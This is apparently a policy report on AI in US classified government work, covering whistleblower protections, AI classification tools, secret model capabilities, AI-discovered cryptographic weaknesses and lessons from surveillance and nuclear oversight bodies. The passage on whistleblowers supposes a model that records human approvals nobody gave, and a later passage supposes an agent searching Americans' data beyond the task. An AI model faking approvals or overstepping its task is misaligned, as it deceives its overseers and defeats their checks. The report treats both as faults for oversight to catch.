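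Leaks have also become riskier for reporters and their sources. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew rules that had limited its power to obtain journalists' records in leak investigations. In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new rules on seeking unauthorised information.

Some information becomes public without a leak. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency said in an unclassified memo that it did not think it needed a warrant to use phone location data it had bought. The *New York Times* reported on the memo within days. A member of Congress who asks for an unclassified answer about AI could likewise give reporters a document to quote, without exposing an official to prosecution.

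### Three people who see the same fault

Suppose a model on a classified network has to get a person's approval before it changes a file, but it starts recording approvals that nobody gave. The table shows what different people could do if they noticed this.

| Who notices | Lawful recipients | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of an intelligence agency | Supervisors, the agency head, an inspector general or, by secure means, the intelligence committees | A law against retaliation, including over clearances | The employee generally cannot take a retaliation claim to court |
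| Employee of a military contractor | Pentagon contract officials, an inspector general, GAO, members of Congress or responsible managers at the company | A complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general, then a jury trial if that fails | The law excludes work for intelligence agencies, where the weaker intelligence rules apply |
| Cleared engineer at an AI company | The same as for other contractors' employees, if the company supplies the Pentagon directly or as a subcontractor | The same, on the same condition | Uncleared safety staff are not lawful recipients of classified details |

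None of the whistleblower protections for contractor employees allows them to disclose classified information to someone who is not authorized to receive it. An employee can complain to a member of Congress, but would have to arrange a secure way to share classified details rather than email them to the member's office.

#### The intelligence employee

Intelligence employees can use a special procedure to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and the agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about policy. Repeated false approvals might qualify, though a single invented source probably would not.

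The procedure can fail when the complaint is about someone powerful. In August 2019 an intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found it urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department disagreed. Following a public dispute, Congress received the complaint about six weeks after it was filed. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

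#### The contractor's employee

The law for military contractors protects reports of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, violations of law connected with a contract, and a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It does not list danger to national security. The danger to life would be plain if the false approvals came from a model that helps choose targets, but if they came from one that translates documents, the employee might have to argue that the supplier had grossly mismanaged its contract by ignoring the fault.

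#### The cleared engineer

An engineer at a company such as OpenAI would want to tell the safety team, who would understand the fault best. But the engineer is not allowed to share classified details with uncleared colleagues, and even a cleared safety researcher may lack the need-to-know for that programme. An engineer who told them anyway could lose their clearance and face prosecution.

The engineer may be able to pass on an unclassified version. Saying that a model invented approvals reveals little about an operation, and the safety team could try to reproduce the behaviour with made-up files. But the engineer should not decide alone what is safe to share. The government's classification guidance for the contract should settle some cases, and a government official can review a written description. That official may work for the office the report would embarrass, so the engineer may still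 need to go to an inspector general.

The need for a clearance also weakens the engineer's protection. If the government withdraws the clearance, the company can truthfully say that the engineer can no longer do the job, and courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions.

Employees can speak publicly about AI policy if they reveal nothing secret. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees did so by filing a brief, in a personal capacity, that supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Company agreements can discourage even this kind of speech. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

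### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would help with some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it went to committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the protections in mid-October, and there is no public sign that they have become law. The original bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January.

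The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report an AI-related violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a responsible person at their company. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

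Including national security would help the engineer whose model falsifies approvals in a translation tool. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure and does not mention classified information, so the engineer would still need to find someone entitled to receive it. The bill also restricts only employers, so it may not protect the engineer's security clearance, which the government controls.

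Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but criticise the words "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. On a classified network, the evidence about that response might itself be secret. Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill leaves out researchers at outside testing organisations, because the developer does not employ them, and want it to cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

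State laws are less useful for classified work. According to Sayidali and colleagues, California protects warnings about AI dangers only above a catastrophic threshold. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which workers qualify. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through an anonymous portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). An engineer who sent classified information there could still face federal charges, because anonymity does not make the disclosure lawful.

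### Using AI to decide what stays secret

The Pentagon plans to use AI in classifying information. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial within six months, according to a memo described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If it succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, the initial decisions that information needs protection.

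The case for automation is strong. An Air Force notice in August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. One person reading a page a minute would need roughly 1,300 working years to get through the backlog. A tool that found pages that no longer need protection could help agencies release old records and answer requests sooner. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

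He also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many individually harmless releases. Officials might respond by making the tool more cautious, which they already have reason to do because a leaked secret is more likely to end a career than a needlessly withheld page. A tool that learned from past decisions could also repeat the over-classification it is meant to correct.

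Automated decisions could also be harder to challenge. To use the first exemption in court, an agency has to explain why disclosure would do harm. An official who just accepted the tool's suggestion may be unable to give a good reason, but a judge might not notice if the tool also drafted the explanation. Lawrence reports that the Pentagon did not immediately say which models it would use. The Pentagon could publish how often human reviewers overrule the tool, and whether they do so to release or withhold information, without revealing the information itself.

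## Does classified access hide how capable AI has become?

Classified networks probably do not hide AI models much stronger than those the public can use. In the cases with known dates, models reached those networks weeks or months after their public release. There is better evidence of hidden capability inside AI companies, whose staff use new models before anyone else does. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, and neither the companies nor the government has published the details.

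### Weights, uses and results

A government could have a secret model that is better than any public one. It could also get more out of a public model by giving it secret files and special tools, or by having the developer train it to refuse fewer requests. Or it could hide results. An agency might, for example, use an ordinary commercial model to find a flaw in a popular phone and tell nobody.

Classified access could mislead the public about AI in three ways. If a model's weights were secret, public tests would be a poor guide to what AI can do. If an agency used a public model in unusual ways, the tests could accurately show what the model can do but not what the agency could do with it. And if an agency hid its results, people could have the same model and still not know that the agency had used it to break into their phones.

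### Models arrive late on secret networks

Most cases with public dates involve OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026), GPT-5.2 became available in the company's secret and top-secret clouds on 15 January 2026, 35 days after its public release. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives the date when two newer models became available on an unclassified government cloud.

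| Model | Public release | Arrival | Gap | Where it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, when Microsoft disclosed it | About 14 months | Isolated cloud for intelligence agencies |
| o3 | April 2025 | May 2025 | About a month | Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 35 days | Secret and top-secret clouds |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | July 2026 | 24 August 2026 | Three to eight weeks | Unclassified government cloud |

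The gap has shrunk since GPT-4, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to cut it to 30 days. But staff can't necessarily use a model once it reaches a classified cloud. Six weeks after Microsoft's announcement, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* reported that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. If both accounts are right, either the Pentagon had not yet approved GPT-5.2 or only other agencies were using it. Pentagon staff would then have waited at least 11 weeks for it.

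Sources in the same article said it could be three months or longer before the military again had a tool as powerful as Claude on its classified networks, and that fully replacing Claude could take a year or more. Staff would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, rethink how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the new models worked as expected. The Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work 195 days after President Trump's order.

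Switching suppliers takes longer than updating a model, so these figures overstate the usual delay. They are more useful as evidence about whether the Pentagon had a secret frontier model. If it did, it would have had little reason to spend more than six months moving to commercial models, or to threaten to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. An intelligence agency could still have had a model too secret for the rest of the Pentagon to use, but there is no public evidence of one.

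Officials' complaints about their tools mostly concern unclassified systems. In September 2026 one official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, where they said they could not build agents or use the model inside their inbox. The limit on agents may not apply to every user, since Pentagon staff had taught sailors to build them in July. ChatGPT also reached the portal almost two months later than the early July date OpenAI had expected (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*).

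We can't judge from these accounts how good the tools on secret networks are. Staff on those networks often use models through other software, such as Maven, which may connect a model to more data than GenAI.mil does.

### Getting more out of the same model

An agency with an older model may be able to do things that the public cannot do with a newer one. An NSA operator could use a government version that refuses fewer requests, and could give it a list of secret software flaws to try and intercepted messages that show how a target network's owners work. People testing the public version would learn little about what the operator could achieve.

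How much access to classified data and tools adds to AI's capabilities is unknown. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, has suggested that the military uses models to combine more intelligence than a human analyst could and to predict what forces might need in a conflict. Companies do similar work with their own data, so outsiders have some idea of how useful it is. They know much less about what a model could do with the NSA's hacking tools, which have no legal commercial equivalent.

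The Pentagon may not fully know how its own units use AI either. In February, Defense One noted that the Pentagon was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. Individual units could have found impressive uses that headquarters had not heard about, but the department does not appear to be carefully managing a secret lead in AI.

### Early access to Mythos

Some officials got access to a frontier model before the public did. Anthropic had shared Mythos only with selected organisations. From April 2026, government agencies, reportedly including the NSA, also had access to it. By June the public could use Fable, which the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* describes as a version of Mythos with reduced capabilities in areas such as hacking, biology and AI research.

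The government remained interested in Mythos while it was trying to remove Anthropic's other products. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

The NSA's staff could therefore test hacking skills that most people could not. But Anthropic had publicly announced the model and described what it could do, and private companies were using it too. In July Anthropic also published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which reports that researchers used an early version of the model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to find a new attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

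Early access also doesn't give the whole government a better model. A few NSA specialists might be testing a model that is months from release while an analyst in the same agency summarises reports with an old one. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were in the government's testing programme, so the public cannot tell which unreleased models the specialists have seen.

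### The weaknesses nobody will name

The cryptographic findings of late 2026 are the clearest case of a hidden result. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

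*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that they had discussed the matter privately with the administration since the summer. Outside experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

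#### What the NSA asked for

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and give the agency a first look at significant findings.

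The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause, and VandeHei was unsure whether all three companies had stopped. Several news organisations have reported the request, but they may have spoken to the same people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that officials were right to decide who sees such work and when, which comes close to confirming some government control.

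A first look at a new model would be useful to the NSA for two reasons. The agency protects American communications, so it could warn the owners of vulnerable systems. It also breaks foreign codes, so it could exploit a weakness before anyone else knew to fix it. The public could not tell whether the agency was warning owners or exploiting the weaknesses it found.

#### What outsiders have worked out

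*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects clues from experts who don't have access to the findings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had told people to replace. He inferred that the companies may have found an attack on common forms of elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such method was "broken". Cryptographers call a method broken if any attack on it works faster than it should, even if the attack is still too slow to use. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

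Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, since it employs a very large number of mathematicians. Nobody without access to the classified records can tell, but if it did, the companies had only rediscovered something the government was already hiding.

Nothing suggests that the companies made these discoveries on classified networks. The secrecy began in their own laboratories, and the government then helped maintain it.

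### Models that only company staff can use

Companies keep stronger models to themselves for a while even when no government asks them to. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper by Acharya and Delaney, gives an example from the summer of 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not be available for months. Acharya and Delaney argue that such models will be the first to develop dangerous skills, such as designing biological weapons, and that policymakers and outside auditors cannot see them.

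The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, estimates that in early 2026 leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The delay has ordinary causes, since staff need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

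The two-month figure is rough because outsiders cannot test the models in question. Adding the 35 days that GPT-5.2 took to reach Microsoft's secret cloud would put an intelligence analyst about three months behind the developer's own staff.

The concern in the two papers is that the government knows too little, whereas most concerns about classified AI are that the public knows too little. The America First Policy Institute points out that Executive Order 14409's review covers models that a company plans to share with others, so a company could keep its best model for internal use and perhaps never show it to officials. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had never released a model. The institute suggests requiring companies to give the government access as soon as a model beats their previous best, or at least to report regularly on what their internal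 models can do.

By December the government seemed better informed than the institute had feared. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The report does not name the models or its sources. If it is accurate, company and government secrecy are starting to overlap, because a company may keep using a model internally after officials reject it, without the public ever hearing of it.

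Companies usually want to publicise what their hidden models can do. OpenAI announced its olympiad result within days because it made the company look good, but publishing the cryptographic findings could have helped attackers. The public is therefore more likely to hear early about a model's mathematical ability than about its skill at finding security weaknesses.

### Could a government train a frontier model unseen?

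A government that wanted secret weights could try to train its own model. Take a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly the size of the largest known runs in 2025. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. The number of chips needed to finish in 100 days is:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 145,000 chips

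At about $30,000 each, the chips would cost over $4 billion. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 200 megawatts, as much as the homes in a city of several hundred thousand people. Newer chips are more efficient, but newer models need more computing power.

The United States spends about $100 billion a year on intelligence, so money would not be its main obstacle. Hiding the chips and the electricity would be much harder. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's best ones, so investors and rival customers might notice a large order. A 200-megawatt site needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. The NSA's data centre in Utah draws only about 65 megawatts, and journalists described it before it opened.

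Known government computers are too small for the training run. Venado, for example, has 2,560 chips of roughly this kind and would take more than 15 years to complete it.

Staffing would be another problem, because relatively few people have trained a frontier model and most of them work for a handful of companies. Their colleagues would notice if dozens left for jobs they could not discuss. Many of these researchers could not get a clearance, because over half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals, according to the America First Policy Institute.

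A government could hide a data centre's purpose more easily than the building itself. It could rent space from a cloud company and lie about what the chips were for. China could also order a domestic developer to keep quiet, although American export controls have limited China's supply of advanced chips. A completely secret frontier model is therefore possible but unlikely, and secrecy would become harder as training runs grew.

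There are cheaper ways to get secret weights, and they would leave little evidence visible in satellite images. An agency could train an existing model further on classified data, which would need far fewer chips than training a new one and could happen inside an existing classified cloud. The resulting model might be much better than any public model at a narrow task, such as recognising a certain navy's radio signals, but no better in general. Officials could also persuade a company to give them an unreleased model and withhold it from everyone else.

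### Two old secrets in cryptography

Governments have hidden important mathematical results before. In 1970 James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American academics independently discovered and published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and these became the basis of secure online shopping and banking. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997.

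GCHQ kept its staff's discovery secret for more than two decades, but it was ahead of the public for only two to four years and made little practical use of the methods at the time. A secret discovery may therefore give a government less of an advantage than the length of the secrecy suggests.

The comparison is a poor guide to secret models because Cocks needed no special equipment, so GCHQ had no purchases or buildings to hide. It is more useful for secret results, though AI could make the lead much shorter. Anthropic and OpenAI both found cryptographic weaknesses within the same few months. They have not said whether they found the same ones, but a third company with a similar model might soon find those weaknesses too.

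The other case is closer to the events of 2026, because a company and an intelligence agency kept the secret together. In the early 1970s IBM was designing the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 its designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that involves encrypting pairs of messages with a chosen difference and comparing the results, and they strengthened the cipher against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret because it would also have worked against many other ciphers. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990, and an IBM designer confirmed in 1994 that the company had discovered it earlier.

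This secret gave IBM and the NSA a lead of about 16 years and made the cipher hard for outsiders to judge. Many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the components that IBM had strengthened. They had some reason to, because the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

A 16-year lead is much less likely today. Few people outside government and large companies studied cryptography in 1974, but thousands do now, some with the help of AI models. In the Reuters story, Soghoian predicts that foreign AI companies will do the research that American ones may not. One of the story's sources cited estimates that Chinese models were about 90 days behind American ones.

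The public is also more exposed now than it was then. IBM fixed its cipher before anyone depended on it, so people were safer without knowing why. The weaknesses found in 2026 appear to be in cryptography that people already use, so its users will remain exposed until they replace it.

### Forecasts and public risk assessments

Forecasters can roughly correct for the models that companies keep to themselves. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model two months ahead of the best public one would handle tasks about 40% longer. A forecaster who knew the gap could adjust for it, and could check the adjustment when the company released the model.

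Anyone predicting when AI will change military operations should allow extra time between a model's release and its use by analysts, because models reach classified networks late. This delay has little effect on predictions of what AI will be able to do.

Secret results are much harder to allow for. To someone forecasting in October 2026 when AI would find a weakness in widely used cryptography, the published attacks on HAWK and simplified AES would have suggested that this was getting closer. The forecaster would not have known that two companies had already used AI to find one. Outsiders still cannot use the discovery to measure the pace of progress, because the companies will not publish the dates.

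On 2 December the NSA issued a separate notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). This need not contradict the three agencies' statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, since a serious weakness can take years to exploit. But people who have to protect themselves, such as a bank's security team, cannot tell from the two announcements whether they have months or years to act.

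Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027. They previously expected this to take several years. Because both companies know what the weaknesses are, their haste may be the best public evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. This evidence is ambiguous, because AI companies are unusually attractive targets and may be acting out of caution.

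Too much alarm can also cause harm. Soghoian fears that organisations will replace their encryption too quickly and cause outages. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply after the December announcement, although no one had publicly confirmed that the weaknesses affected it. Naming the affected algorithms would let their users prioritise repairs and reassure everyone else, but attackers would also learn which algorithms to target.

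## What can be learned from the oversight of other secret programmes?

Outsiders already review secret surveillance and nuclear weapons work, and some of them can stop it. They have found faults that the agencies missed, mainly by checking records of real work, but have made mistakes when they relied on an agency's own account. Their methods would suit AI better than their timetables, because an annual report may describe a model no longer in use. British and Canadian reviewers have begun to look at AI, but they do not appear to have published findings about a particular model.

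| Body | Access | Technical help | Power | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government files or reports | Outside advisers whom the court appoints | Can refuse to approve surveillance | Redacted opinions |
| US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nuclear weapons sites, their staff and records | Its own engineers, some of them based at the sites | Recommends only | Recommendations and weekly site reports |
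| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Records of about 600 public bodies, including the intelligence agencies | Inspectors and a panel of six experts | Can refuse many kinds of warrant | An annual report with error counts |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Everything except Cabinet confidences | Its own staff, who may inspect systems | Recommends only | Redacted reviews |

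### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is made up of federal judges who hear surveillance cases in secret. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it reviewed the rules for collecting foreigners' communications without individual warrants and for searching them for Americans' information. The judges used to hear almost only from the government. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), they can now appoint outside advisers with security clearances, known as amici, who must take part in every annual review of the programme.

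The government must tell the court when an agency breaks the rules, which gives the judges unusually detailed figures. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes audits of 19,364 FBI searches in 17 field divisions. The auditors found that 171 of the searches, or 0.9%, did not meet the legal standard. One division made 46 of those errors in 396 searches, so 2% of the searches accounted for more than a quarter of the errors. A model's average error rate could obscure a similar cluster, for example if the model translated Arabic well but Pashto badly.

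The same opinion describes a fault that the audits had missed. An FBI system had a filter that let users pick someone who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's messages. The Justice Department concluded in February 2025 that each selection was a search under the rules. The department could not tell whether past searches had been proper because it lacked historical data. The FBI switched the filter off. The Brennan Center complains that the FBI had not counted or tracked these searches.

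An AI agent could repeat this mistake on a much larger scale. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to map an arms dealer's contacts, and the agent searches the data for five Americans along the way. The rules require "the person conducting the query" to have a specific factual basis for it, and they require the agency to record each search term that concerns an American. No published opinion appears to settle who counts as the person conducting the query when software chooses the terms. The court could make the agencies answer that question before it approves their rules, a power that inspectors general lack.

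In February 2025 the court refused to approve a new counter-narcotics programme because it found that the rules did not protect Americans' information well enough. It approved the programme 48 days later, on 9 April, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The judges made slower progress on an NSA system that searched the data automatically. In 2024 they called the government's answers "insufficient" and asked whether the NSA could suspend the searches. The government replied that suspension "would significantly degrade" the agency's intelligence, and that it was still working out whether the searches met the legal standard.

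The public learns about all this late, if at all. The law sets a 180-day limit for publishing such rulings, and ODNI released the March 2025 opinion after 178 days. A further ruling, from March 2026, reportedly orders agencies to re-engineer their filter tools (The American Prospect, 2026). It was 72 days overdue when EPIC sued for it, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the government is breaking the law by withholding it.

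This kind of review may soon end. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, although the court still supervises the orders already in force (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Those orders run until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and others insist on major reforms first. Without a renewal, the judges would approve individual targets but no longer review the whole programme each year.

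### The nuclear safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after years of safety problems at ageing nuclear weapons plants. It has about a hundred staff, many of them engineers, and costs roughly $40 million a year. Some staff work permanently at sites such as Los Alamos and write weekly reports, which the Board publishes.

The Board sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them, and it can go to the president about an imminent danger, but it cannot close a building. In October 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the Energy Department's guideline dose of radiation. The secretary accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened the building. But the Board was still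 raising concerns about the building's safety a decade later.

The Board's access has also depended on continued support from Congress. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted which facilities and information the Board could see. Congress strengthened the Board's right of access the following year.

The Board does not appear to have published anything about AI. It could probably examine a model that wrote instructions for handling plutonium, because a mistake in them could cause an accident. Its remit would not cover most other work that Los Alamos does with OpenAI's o3.

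### Britain's commissioner

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, oversees surveillance by British public bodies, including MI5, the domestic security service. Many warrants need approval from both a minister and one of Leveson's judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges. His office's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows that the judicial commissioners refused 13 applications that year, out of about 7,200 in the categories with figures for both applications and refusals. They also asked for more information in 93 cases, which led some applicants to revise their requests. The low refusal rate could mean that agencies prepare their applications carefully, that the judges defer to them, or both.

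Leveson's inspectors have a right to see documents, but in 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give him certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and received them in September 2024.

The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. Much of the increase came from MI5's use of large sets of personal data, where reported errors rose from 43 to 113. MI5 had begun to audit more thoroughly the reasons staff gave for examining this data, and most of the errors were typing mistakes. Better checking therefore explains at least part of the increase.

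#### The Agent X case

Leveson's office had a much worse failure with Agent X, a neo-Nazi informant for MI5 who was accused of attacking his partner. An MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that he was an informant, but MI5 told courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying this. When IPCO inspected the case in 2022, its draft report correctly found that MI5 had disclosed his role. MI5 denied it, and IPCO removed the finding, relying partly on MI5's evidence to the High Court.

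The journalist, Daniel De Simone, knew that the denial was false. He writes in *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* that the final report cited his witness statement as confirming the denial, although it did not. An independent investigation later found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) states that MI5 gave the office incorrect assurances more than once. Lawless (2026) reports in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that the home secretary promised to strengthen oversight of the agency.

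#### The expert panel and AI

Leveson has a Technology Advisory Panel of six experts, chaired by the computer scientist Muffy Calder. Its members joined inspections of MI5, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service SIS in 2024. They can explain what a system does, but their advice does not bind the judicial commissioners.

On 26 March 2025 the office published its "scope of interest" in AI, which it now uses in inspections. The scope covers AI that helps staff to apply for warrants, analyse intercepted data or decide what to delete. It covers off-the-shelf software as well as custom tools, so it could cover a frontier model. In April 2025 the panel published a guide to judging whether an AI model is the right tool for a task, listed on IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page. The guide covers the whole life of a model, from the first idea to the use of its results.

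The office is mainly interested in privacy, and wants to know whether AI lets agencies investigate more people or intrude further into their lives (IPCO, 2025). Inspectors with that remit might notice if a model searched the wrong person's messages. But like American civil liberties officers, they would have little reason to check whether it had invented sources.

### Canada's review of AI

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review national security work in any federal department. It cannot stop an operation. Departments respond to its recommendations but do not have to follow them, and the agency tracks whether they do what they promised.

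Canada's signals intelligence agency removes Canadians' names from its reports but gives them to other departments on request. In one of its early reviews, NSIRA examined 2,351 past disclosures and found that 28% of the requests lacked sufficient justification. The signals agency had approved 99% of the requests it received, so its approval rate did not reveal the problem.

On 27 October 2025 NSIRA wrote to ministers to announce a review of AI across Canadian national security. According to its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), NSIRA will examine how departments define, use and govern AI, and may inspect some technical systems itself. The review is meant to provide a baseline for later ones. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) reports that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service planned to trial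 AI for transcription and translation in early 2026. The review could therefore examine some tools before they are widely used. No findings appear to be public as of early December 2026.

The reviewers also have less money. NSIRA's *2026–27 Departmental Plan* provides C$10.6 million and 54 staff for reviews and complaints, and NSIRA warns that staff cuts may affect its ability to carry out its mandate.

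### Which features would work for AI?

#### A duty to report errors

The American court receives a notice of every improper FBI search that officials find. This is manageable because the FBI made only 7,413 searches for Americans' information in the latest yearly count. Under the same rule, if a model invented a source in 0.3% of a million summaries, officials would have to file 3,000 notices. Agencies could still report serious faults individually, such as an AI agent deleting records, and estimate the rate of ordinary mistakes from a random sample.

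A random sample also avoids the difficulty with MI5's figures. If one agency reports twice as many AI errors as another, it may have a worse model or may have searched harder for them. Error rates from samples of known size are much easier to compare, provided both agencies check the answers equally well.

Replacing a model every few months makes trends harder, but not impossible, to follow. By a standard statistical formula, auditors need to check about 2,300 summaries from each version to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that a new model's error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. At ten minutes each, checking the new version takes about 380 hours, or two weeks for five people. They could finish before the next replacement, but not if they waited for an annual review to start. They should also give both versions some of the same tasks to make the comparison fair, because analysts may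 use the new model for harder work.

#### Technical staff on site

The nuclear board's resident staff are probably the best precedent for overseeing fast-changing models. A reviewer who worked inside an agency would know when a new version arrived, what analysts had started using it for and what they complained about informally. A visiting panel such as Britain's would depend more on what the agency chose to show it.

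Resident staff, however, may come to see problems as the agency does, and restricted programmes could exclude them. The nuclear board's engineers can inspect the same building for decades, but staff overseeing AI would have to learn how a new model behaves several times a year. Rotating the staff would make them less likely to adopt the agency's view, but would also make it harder for them to keep up with new models.

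#### Unclassified summaries

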